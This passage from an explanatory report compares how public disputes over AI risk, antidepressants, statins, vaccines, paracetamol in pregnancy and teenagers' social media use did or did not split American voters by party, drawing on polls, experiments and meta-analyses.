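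The study measured polarisation by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one. Among people willing to sign, the balanced petition's share rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and by 6.1 points after the balanced one. The statements had the most effect on people who initially held the opposite view. Pessimists became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic statement, and optimists worried more about jobs after reading the pessimistic one. If their views of AI had already been tied to group identity, more of them would probably have resisted the opposing statement.

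The effects were similar in all three countries and did not differ significantly by political ideology. But they had faded when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and only about 3% of the original sample went on to sign a petition. The politician in the experiment was also invented, so participants could not follow a leader they already trusted or reject one they disliked, which is what usually divides voters by party. The experiment shows that arguments about AI don't polarise people by themselves, but Trump and his opponents could still do so.

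Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties avoided AI because it offered them no useful division and nobody knew who would gain or lose from it. That explanation was reasonable for 2024, but by 2026 Democratic campaigns had got around the problem by talking about electricity bills and billionaires, on which their voters already had firm views.

### What left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover

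Voters also learn about AI from the news, and the risks they read about depend partly on the outlet. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the harms each one described and sort them into seven types. Their American sample had 7,893 articles from 69 news sites, which they grouped by political leaning using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. An article could cover several types of risk:

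| Share of articles covering | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Outlets nearer the centre sometimes fell outside the range of these figures. Those rated right of centre, a separate group from the right-leaning outlets in the table, covered economic, social and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%.

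Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but often focused on different victims. Readers of both could agree that biased AI was a serious problem but want opposite things done about it. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Coverage of malicious use was similarly divided. Right-leaning outlets feared that the government would use AI to suppress conservative views, while left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

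Coverage of unsafe or unreliable AI systems had none of this partisan language. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. This is some evidence that conservatives were not bound to dismiss existential risk, and it fits the 2023 polls, in which Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

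The comparison includes only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, and it excludes much of the national press because the researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls. The sample also ends before Trump returned to office, so it cannot show how conservative outlets responded when he began calling the danger a hoax.

### Will AI be absorbed into existing divisions?

Dolan takes Borwein and colleagues' findings to suggest that AI will become part of the existing political divide rather than create a new one. People already have views on corporations, unions and regulation, and can apply them to AI without learning much about it. Colorado's insurance vote is a small example. Partisan gaps were also wider in polls from September 2026, after Trump's position had become well known, which is consistent with this view.

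The other view is that opinion on AI does not follow party lines. Evidence for this includes the two super PAC networks with an arm in each party, the ballot measures, and Republicans such as Hawley and Rogers who sounded more worried than many Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bipartisan backlash that forced AI's supporters to change tactics.

Each view seems right about some questions. The parties mostly take their old sides where AI raises an old dispute, over racial discrimination or the size of government, but they have not yet done so where the dispute is new or local. By the summer of 2026 most Republicans also opposed having new data centres nearby, so the issue had not split the parties as other environmental issues have. Existential risk is harder to classify. Neither party has made it a party issue, but the president has clearly opposed the warnings,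 and such a strong cue could still divide voters if other Republicans begin to repeat it.

Votes in Congress would be a better test than campaign statements, because members would have to choose between their president and their stated concerns. The newly elected Congress first meets in January 2027, and Basu expects that any serious regulation would have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. NBC projected on election night that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). If 258 Democrats all voted for a bill, it would still need 32 Republicans in the House, plus Republican votes in the Senate.

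## Medicines and vaccines

Doctors and researchers have argued bitterly over common medicines for decades without dividing the political parties. Vaccines also caused little party division in the United States until fairly recently, but Democrats and Republicans are now far apart on some of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses both medicines and vaccines, so a difference in regulator cannot explain why vaccines became more divisive.

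### Antidepressants and the regulator's files

To get a drug licensed in the United States, a company must normally show the FDA at least two sound trials in which the drug beat a placebo. The law sets no minimum size for the benefit. The company must also submit the results of failed trials, including unpublished ones, so the agency's files are more complete than the medical journals.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen a success rate of 94%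 (48 of 51), while the rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The published trials also overstated the average effect, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

In the same year, the psychologist Irving Kirsch and colleagues analysed FDA data on four of the drugs. Patients on a drug improved by 9.6 points on a standard depression scale, and patients on a placebo by 7.8. The 1.8-point difference was less than the 3 points that Britain's health guidance body had treated as clinically significant. Kirsch argued that companies and psychiatrists had exaggerated the benefits. Many psychiatrists replied that he was dismissing a treatment that helps seriously ill people, and that his claims could frighten patients off it.

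Turner and a colleague, Robert Rosenthal, pointed out that the two teams had found almost the same effect, 0.31 and 0.32 standard deviations, but disagreed about how to describe it. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on a placebo about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a drug with no effect. In 2018 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues pooled 522 trials with 116,477 patients and found that all 21 drugs worked better than a placebo, with an average effect of 0.30. This is strong evidence that the drugs work on average, but it could not settle how large a benefit is worth having.

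The FDA also shaped the argument about harm when it ordered its strongest type of warning for antidepressants in 2004. It acted after pooled trials in children and adolescents found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Critics thought the warning was overdue, while some psychiatrists later blamed it for leaving depressed teenagers untreated.

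### Statins and their side effects

The dispute over statins, which lower cholesterol, was mainly British. In October 2013 two articles in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, said that 18–20% of users suffered side effects. Rory Collins, an Oxford professor who helped lead the main collaboration of statin researchers, demanded a retraction. He told *The Guardian* that the articles had probably done more harm than Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Sceptics answered that Collins's group exaggerated the benefits for people at low risk of heart disease and would not share its data on individual patients.

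The disputed figure came from a study with no comparison group, which could not separate the effects of the drug from aches people would have had anyway. The authors withdrew the statement in 2014, though an independent panel let the articles stand. In 2022 Collins's collaboration pooled 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants, and 27.1% of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, against 26.6% of those on a placebo. A small British trial explains why so many patients were still sure the drug was to blame. Its 60 participants, who had all given up statins because of side effects, rated their symptoms at 16.3 out of 100 in months when they took a statin, 15.4 on a placebo and 8.0 when they took nothing.

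Pollsters have rarely compared party supporters' views of either drug, but no party took a position on them when these arguments were at their height. Licensing a drug doesn't oblige anyone to take it. Most patients heard about these drugs from a doctor, and politicians had little to vote on. That may be changing. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary since February 2025, has attacked antidepressants as well as vaccines, and Aseem Malhotra, who wrote one of the *BMJ* articles, became an adviser to a group that supports Kennedy's programme.

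### Why hepatitis B stayed quiet and HPV did not

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, and there is a vaccine against each. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements in the 1990s with little controversy, but the HPV vaccine became the subject of a national political fight in 2006 and 2007. Comparing the two vaccines is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers set up the comparison.

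*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) traces the difference to decisions by Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine. To establish its product before the FDA approved a rival from GlaxoSmithKline, Merck applied for fast-track review, which the agency reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, but relying on it limited approval to girls. Merck then paid for a nationwide campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. According to Kahan, under ordinary review the FDA would have approved both companies' vaccines for both sexes about three years later.

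| | Hepatitis B | HPV |
|---|---|---|
| Initial recommendation | All children | Girls aged 11 or 12 |
| Route to school requirements | Routine rules from health officials | Bills in state legislatures |
| Coverage that Kahan reports | About 90% of children | 33% of girls and 7% of boys |

According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, most parents first heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from a paediatrician and about the HPV vaccine from news coverage of a political fight. Medical experts had warned that Merck's approach would cause trouble. Kahan writes that officials never considered the warnings because neither the FDA nor the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a procedure for judging how introducing a vaccine would affect what the public heard about it.

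The campaign largely failed. New Mexico's legislature passed a requirement, but the governor vetoed it. Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered one in 2007, which observers took as a sign that conservative opposition might ease. Then Merck's contributions to Perry's re-election campaign became public, and the legislature overturned the order. By 2009 only Virginia, where Merck planned a factory, and the District of Columbia had adopted requirements.

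The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines are an imperfect comparison. Doctors usually give the hepatitis B vaccine to infants, who can catch the virus from their mothers at birth, so parents need not think about sex. A vaccine for 11-year-old girls raises that subject even if it is introduced with little publicity. Partisan cable news was also much stronger in 2006, when the HPV vaccine was introduced, than in the early 1990s. The gap in vaccination rates partly reflects the school requirements themselves and the difficulty of getting teenagers to return for three doses. Acceptance of the HPV vaccine has since grown, and by 2023 about 61% of American teenagers were up to date with it.

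A quiet introduction did not protect hepatitis B vaccination from controversy everywhere. France suspended its school programme in 1998 after reports that the vaccine might cause multiple sclerosis, a link that later research did not support. This safety scare did not stem from the kind of party conflict seen in the United States.

### Arguments and advocates: the 2010 experiment

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested whether a public argument could produce such a division. They surveyed 1,538 American adults online in 2007, after measuring their values on the two scales of cultural cognition. Everyone read that some public health experts favoured vaccinating all girls and others opposed it. Before answering the questions, 254 people read nothing more, and 252 read a short argument for vaccination and another against. The remaining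 1,032 read the same two arguments, each under a photograph of an invented professor and a list of the professor's books. One professor's list included *The War on American Manhood*, and another's included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers had pretested four professors to make sure that people guessed their values correctly, and assigned them to the arguments at random.

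Seven questions about safety, benefits and sexual behaviour made up a scale from 1 to 4, on which people who saw more risk than benefit scored higher. The table shows estimated scores for hierarchical individualists, who favour traditional rank and self-reliance, and egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and solidarity.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Difference |
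|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's usual view from a like-minded advocate | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each side's usual view from an advocate with opposing values | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced arguments widened the difference between the two groups by 0.41 points. But both groups became more worried, and the average score rose by 0.50, from 2.31 to 2.81. Reading both sides therefore raised concern about the vaccine more than it divided people, even though one of the two arguments favoured the vaccine. This widening explained only about 1% of the variance in scores, while whether people read any arguments explained 9%.

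The effect of the advocates is the more informative result because it partly answers the objection that people simply judge evidence by their prior beliefs. The researchers assigned advocates at random, so prior beliefs about the vaccine should have been similar on average whichever professors people saw. The professors' apparent values still changed how risky people thought the vaccine was. People may have been protecting their standing in a group, or they may just have thought an expert who shared their values was more likely to be honest.

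These scores come from a statistical model of typical people, and the rows for like-minded and opposing advocates assume the most extreme match the model allows. The full model explained 7% of the variance among people who saw advocates. The experiment also had no condition in which the experts agreed. It is good evidence that a visible conflict between experts with different values can divide people. Kahan also claims that parents of every outlook would have followed their paediatricians, but this rests mainly on what happened with hepatitis B.

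### How the COVID-19 gap opened

COVID-19 vaccination divided the parties far more than HPV did, and much faster. The table combines older Pew Research Center and KFF polls with two recent ones, so the wording changes from row to row. (KFF is a non-profit that studies health policy.)

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Would get a vaccine (Pew) | 79% | 65% | 14 |
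| Sept 2020 | Would get a vaccine (Pew) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Nov 2020 | Would get a vaccine (Pew) | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| Feb 2021 | Would get it or already had (Pew) | 83% | 56% | 27 |
| Sept 2021 | Had at least one dose (KFF) | 90% | 58% | 32 |
| Sept 2025 | Vaccine is important (Morning Consult) | 81% | 51% | 30 |
| Jan 2026 | Confident it is safe for children (KFF) | 79% | 28% | 51 |

Democrats and Republicans already differed in their willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19 in May 2020, seven months before Americans could get a vaccine. By then they also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, and people who think a disease is mild have less reason to want protection from it. Over the summer, willingness fell by 21 percentage points in both parties, as many people feared that political pressure would rush the approval. In October the FDA told companies to follow at least half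 of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for authorisation, which meant that no vaccine could be authorised before the presidential election.

Between September 2020 and February 2021, willingness to be vaccinated rose by 25 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans, and the gap between the parties nearly doubled. The share of Republicans who had received a dose by September 2021 was close to the share who had been willing in February, so the bitter arguments in between seem to have changed few decisions about the first dose.

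Party leaders sent mixed signals. The vaccine was developed in 2020 under the Trump administration (Morning Consult, 2025), but many on the right attacked it once the Biden administration was distributing it. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. In an experiment that year by Sophia Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Trump and other Republicans endorse the vaccine reported vaccination intentions about 6% higher than those of a control group. Party cues evidently had some effect, but a single cue, even from Trump, was too weak to close a gap of 30 points.

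The gap probably led to more deaths. Jacob Wallace and colleagues matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records. Excess death rates were similar among Republican and Democratic voters until every adult could get a vaccine, after which the rate was 43% higher among Republicans.

### Vaccine opinion in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration cut the number of diseases for which the CDC recommends routine childhood vaccination. The total, 17 before a first round of changes in October 2025, fell to 11. The hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 vaccines all lost their general recommendation. A few weeks later, KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults whether they were confident that particular vaccines were safe for children:

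| Vaccine | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR and polio | 80% or more | 80% or more | Small |
| Hepatitis B | 85% | 61% | 24 |
| Flu | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| COVID-19 | 79% | 28% | 51 |

The margin of error is 6 points for each party and about 8.5 for the difference between them, so chance does not explain the last three gaps. The hepatitis B vaccine, which was the uncontroversial vaccine in Kahan's comparison, now divides the parties, while two older vaccines that kept their recommendation do not. The change in policy may have caused this, but officials may also have chosen vaccines that many of their supporters already distrusted, and dislike of the COVID-19 vaccine may have spread to others. An earlier poll on hepatitis B, broken down by party, would help to separate these explanations.

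Agreement about MMR also looks weaker under a stricter measure. KFF included people who were "somewhat" confident, while the Pew Research Center asked parents about high confidence in childhood vaccines. The 19th (2025) reports that 71% of Democratic parents and 45% of Republican parents had high confidence in the vaccines' effectiveness, and 63% and 29% had high confidence in their safety testing.

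Support for vaccination has recovered slightly from its low. The polling company Gallup found in October 2026 that 72% of adults thought it extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children, up from 69% two years earlier but well below 84% in 2019 and 94% in 2001. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) finds the long decline especially marked among Republicans. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) puts the Republican share at only 27%, but this must be the share who said "extremely important". If it covered both answers, the total could reach 72% only if Republicans and those who lean towards them made up less than 39% of adults, even if everyone else gave one of those answers. The share of Republicans who said "extremely important" fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats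 fell only from 67% to 63%.

Vaccination rates were falling, exemptions from school requirements were rising and measles had returned on a large scale, according to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026).

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen or Tylenol, is one of the most familiar medicines. On 22 September 2025 Trump, with Kennedy alongside, told pregnant women to avoid it because it might cause autism. The claim had some research behind it. In a review published that August, 27 of 46 studies reported a link between paracetamol in pregnancy and disorders such as autism and ADHD.

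It is hard to tell whether taking paracetamol during pregnancy causes autism, because women take it for fever, infection and pain, which might themselves affect the child, and because families differ in their genes. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to address this in 2024 using records of 2.5 million Swedish children. Children whose mothers had used the drug were about 5% more likely than others to receive an autism diagnosis, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings, one exposed before birth and one not. A sibling comparison cannot rule out every error, and Swedish records may omit much casual use, but the result is strong evidence against a substantial effect.

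The regulators were more cautious than the president. The FDA began adding a warning to the label but told doctors that nobody had established a causal link. The European Medicines Agency kept its advice that pregnant women could take the drug when needed. A KFF poll within days of the announcement found that more than half of Republicans thought the claim definitely or probably true, while more than eight in ten Democrats thought it definitely or probably false. Most people chose a "probably" answer, which suggests they were not certain.

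### Testing the explanations

The size of the hazard explains little of this. Hepatitis B and HPV pose broadly similar dangers, and paracetamol became controversial in September 2025 without becoming more dangerous. Novelty explains somewhat more, since the HPV and COVID-19 vaccines were new when they became controversial and the MMR and polio vaccines are old. But paracetamol and the hepatitis B vaccine were already old when they became controversial.

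The way the HPV vaccine was introduced explains the fight over it well, although the patients' age and sex probably mattered too. But how a vaccine is introduced doesn't permanently protect it from political fights, as hepatitis B shows. Doctors remain an unusually trusted source. In a KFF poll, 83% of adults trusted their own doctor on vaccines at least a fair amount. A product that people encounter mainly at their doctor's surgery therefore has an advantage as long as politicians leave it alone.

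A rival explanation is that Republicans object to compulsion more than to vaccines. This fits the HPV dispute, which was over school requirements. It also fits the fall in Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine in schools, from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 in Pew's surveys. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) found that support had fallen further. But the COVID-19 gap had reached 27 points before President Biden announced any broad mandate, and paracetamol has never been compulsory. Most 2024 Trump voters also still favoured required childhood vaccination in a survey reported by Deseret News (2025). Opposition to compulsion probably explains views of school rules better than beliefs about safety.

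Prior distrust is another possible explanation. Some of it had a reasonable basis. Critics of Merck's HPV vaccine pointed out that the company had also made Vioxx, a painkiller it withdrew in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. But distrust of the health authorities came too late to explain how the partisan gap in willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 began. In KFF's polls, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC fell from 90% in April 2020 to 60% in September, but the gap had appeared by May.

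Trust also depends on who is in charge. The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026. Republican trust in government vaccine information rose by about 10 points between 2023 and April 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*. Even so, only 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC in January 2026, a smaller share than among Democrats, so having their own party in power did not restore the trust the agency had lost.

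Party cues fit the widest range of cases, including paracetamol, which introduction or compulsion cannot explain. However, there are no earlier polls on paracetamol or hepatitis B, so nobody can measure how much the cues changed opinion. COVID-19 is a partial exception, because the first gap appeared before party leaders had taken clear sides on a vaccine.

The MMR vaccine could soon provide a better test. Kennedy's cue on measles vaccination has so far been confusing. *About 1 in 3 Americans Say RFK Jr. Recommends Measles Vaccine* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that a third of adults say he recommends vaccinating children against measles and as many say he does not. In the autumn of 2026, Trump issued an executive order calling for changes including splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots. Shortly before, KFF (2026) found that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was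 still high in both parties, though about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier. If cues drive confidence in vaccines, Republican confidence in the combined vaccine should now fall while Democratic confidence holds.

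## Social media and teenagers

Psychologists have argued for years over whether social media harms adolescents' mental health, but Democrats and Republicans have backed many of the same restrictions. This is almost the reverse of the situation with vaccines, where medical experts mostly agree but the parties' supporters are far apart on some of them. The parties do fight over social media, though mostly about what adults may post there.

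### The case that social media causes harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, are the best-known researchers who blame social media for the rise in mental illness among teenagers. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that childhood moved from play to phones in the early 2010s, and that this made a generation more anxious and depressed. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate the question of whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager today from the question of whether the spread of social media caused the rise in mental illness. They admit that the second is harder to establish.

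The argument starts with timing. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international survey of school pupils, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Sceptics reply that many other things changed in those years and that the decline is not global. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes Haidt and Rausch's essay, notes that outside the West young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. The two findings cover different ages and periods, so both can be true. But if social media is the cause, its proponents still need to explain why it does so much more damage in some countries than in others.

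Heavy users also have worse mental health. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. But depression may cause the heavy use, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones.

The two sides disagree even about studies that follow the same people over time, though such studies ought to settle the question. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that they show troubled teenagers using social media more, not social media leading to depression. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies Odgers cites do not support her claim. They point to a large American cohort in which increases in use came before increases in depression, though they accept that some studies find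 effects in both directions.

Other evidence comes from the spread of fast internet, which reached some districts before others. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where it arrived, especially among girls and young women. But broadband also brings games, pornography and new jobs, so the effect may not come from social media. Haidt and Rausch make a similar point about the one study they found with the opposite result. Suicides fell as broadband spread, which the study attributes to a stronger local economy. A study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 avoids much of this problem, and found more symptoms of mental illness soon afterwards. However, it covers only college students and a much simpler Facebook than today's.

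The last premise is that social media harms teenagers partly through its effect on their social groups. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When most other students on their campus would give it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average students would have paid for most of the campus, including themselves, to quit. If teenagers suffer partly because their friends are all online, experiments in which one person quits alone will underestimate the harm. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since supporters can use it to dismiss small effects found in those experiments.

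### The sceptics' case

*The great rewiring*, Odgers's (2024) review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, starts from the principle that serious claims need serious evidence. Hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects of social media and found a mixture of no effects, small effects and contradictory effects. Haidt and Rausch reply that researchers find small effects because they average over people and activities that they should analyse separately.

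Odgers also rejects the claim that phones have "rewired" children's brains, because the largest long-term American study of adolescent brain development has found no drastic changes associated with digital technology. Haidt and Rausch cite the same cohort on depression. The findings do not conflict, since a teenager can become depressed without a drastic change on a brain scan. Haidt and Rausch rely more on the idea that puberty is a sensitive period. Their evidence includes a 2022 study by two leading sceptics, Amy Orben of Cambridge and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, with colleagues. It found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later in girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Haidt and Rausch take this as a reason for a minimum age of 16, but the study found the same pattern at 19, an age the limit would not cover.

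Odgers thinks that blaming social media distracts from the real causes of the crisis, and that age limits are unlikely to work and could backfire. Haidt and Rausch think a mistaken age limit would do little harm, because children would only have to wait a few years, while wrongly calling the platforms safe could damage millions of childhoods. They therefore ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins. Sceptics dispute that social media is probably harmful. They also dispute that a mistaken age limit would do little harm, since isolated teenagers, such as some gay or disabled ones, may lose support they cannot find elsewhere.

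The disagreement is therefore partly about how much proof a restriction needs, as it is among commentators on AI, and the accusations are similar too. NetFamilyNews quotes Odgers as saying that the real threat was not smartphones but a "campaign of misinformation". Yet Odgers calls many of Haidt's proposals reasonable, including stricter moderation and designs that take users' ages into account.

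### How 0.4% can be both small and large

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys covering a total of 355,358 adolescents. Anyone using such data has to choose which screens to count, which answers to include in "well-being" and which background factors to allow for. The British survey alone allowed more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices, so a researcher could pick one that gave a striking result. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which runs many of the combinations and reports the whole spread of results.

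Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescent well-being, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, so knowing how long teenagers spend on their devices is little help in predicting how well they are doing. The figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Splitting teenagers into halves by technology use and again by well-being would put about 52% of the lighter users and 48% of the heavier users in the happier half. Scientific American reported that bullying and smoking marijuana had much larger negative associations with well-being than technology use did in one of the surveys.

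Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020), in *Underestimating digital media harm*, objected to the analysis. They argue that it mixed social media with television and games, girls with boys, and depression with milder kinds of dissatisfaction. When they later reanalysed the same surveys, looking only at social media, girls, and symptoms of depression or anxiety, they found much larger associations. Haidt and Rausch make the same complaint about Jeff Hancock and colleagues' review of 226 studies. Its headline correlation between social media and overall well-being was 0.01, but the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

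Haidt's side calls this problem "blending". Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) say the charge misrepresents their work, which did not lump all years together. A broad average can hide harm to one group, but a researcher who keeps dividing the data will eventually find a group with a large effect by chance. The focus on girls and depression is easier to defend than most such choices, because Twenge had singled them out before the 2019 analysis.

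The same figures can support both verdicts. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, 100 of them heavy users of social media. Ten of the heavy users are depressed, and so are 45 of the other 900. The risk of depression is therefore 10% for heavy users, twice the 5% for everyone else. However, the correlation is only 0.066, and heavy use explains 0.4% of the variance in depression, because most teenagers in both groups are not depressed and most of the depressed ones are not heavy users.

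If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for five of the 55 cases. Among the 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19, the same invented rates would mean about 215,000 extra cases, enough to concern a health minister. A parent could still reasonably think social media is probably not why a particular child is depressed.

But such an effect could not explain the historical trend. Five cases on top of 50 is an increase of 10%, whereas the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had an episode of major depression in the past year more than doubled, from 8% in 2010 to 20% in 2021. To explain most of that rise, social media would need a much larger effect on individuals or a strong effect on whole groups of friends. A small average effect can therefore justify worry about social media, but it does not support the claim that social media caused an epidemic.

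### What happens when people quit

Experiments can avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. Researchers randomly ask some participants to quit or cut down, then compare their mental health with that of people who carried on as usual. Haidt and Rausch rely on a pooled analysis of 32 such experiments with 5,544 participants. Cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, and raised well-being by 0.22.

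The effect of quitting social media on depression is nearly two-thirds of the average effect of antidepressants over a placebo. The comparison favours quitting, because people in a blinded drug trial do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. People who give up Instagram know they have done so, and some may report feeling better because they expected to.

The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of only 0.088 (confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermine claims of causation. The interval includes zero, but it also narrowly includes the 0.19 from the larger analysis, so the result does not rule out a modest benefit. Other researchers split Ferguson's studies by the length of the break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175), and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). Haidt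 and Rausch compare the short-term effect to withdrawal, but people could also just be missing their friends for a few days.

Haidt and Rausch also calculate what the well-being result would mean for a whole population. Scores on a common questionnaire follow a bell curve with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7. About 7.7% of people score below 41, which suggests clinical depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would drop to 5.0%, a fall of about a third, so a small shift in the average can matter at the extremes. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the most depressed people would benefit as much as everyone else and that the improvement would last. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, works with a smaller effect of 0.09 but also thinks it could add up to substantial harm across millions of users, according to WellBeing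 International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). An effect of that size would reduce the share by about a sixth.

Most participants in these experiments were young adults. Orben told the Science Media Centre that, to Orben's knowledge, no high-quality study had removed or greatly reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and tracked the results. Orben is helping to lead such a trial in Bradford, England. The British government has also tried restrictions with 309 families for a month, including a 15-minute daily limit, an overnight curfew and removing the apps (DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots*). The evidence comes from interviews about how families coped, so it can show whether the rules are practical but not how much they improve mental health.

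### What 120 researchers could agree on

In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use* (2025), Capraro, Globig and colleagues used the Delphi method to try to find out what the field agrees on. They asked more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines for their opinions and evidence on 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation*. A smaller team drafted a summary of the evidence, and the panel then rated the summary for accuracy and criticised it, for up to three rounds.

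| Final statement | Rated accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the US | 99.2% |
| Heavy use can cause some sleep problems | 97.6% |
| Evidence does not firmly show that heavy use harms attention | 97.4% |
| Evidence that heavy use causes behavioural addiction is preliminary | 92.2% |
| Evidence cannot show whether a minimum age of 16 would help | 93.7% |
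| Evidence cannot show whether phone-free schools would help | 93.6% |

These percentages measure agreement about the state of the evidence, which several of the statements describe as weak. More than 56% of the panel still thought that each of three measures (delaying smartphones, a minimum age of 16 and phone-free schools) would generally benefit mental health, and fewer than 21% thought it would not. Many researchers evidently expect age limits to work while accepting that nobody has shown that they do.

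Each side can therefore find support in the results. Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, covered them in *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*. A sceptic could have written, just as accurately, that most experts find the evidence for age limits insufficient.

The panel may also have leaned towards Haidt's view. Haidt and Rausch helped to draft the claims, though they took no part in the data analysis or the first draft of the paper. Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and Ferguson were all invited, but none is an author, and more critical panellists seem to have been more likely to drop out. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they used critics' comments to revise the statements. Another version of the paper, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*, avoids the word "consensus".

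Official reviews differ as well. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 of a "profound risk" to young people. That December, the National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) reported that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Such reviews may differ partly because reviewers read different studies. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three high-profile reports and found that they cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources (*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, 2026).

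### Why the parties agree about children

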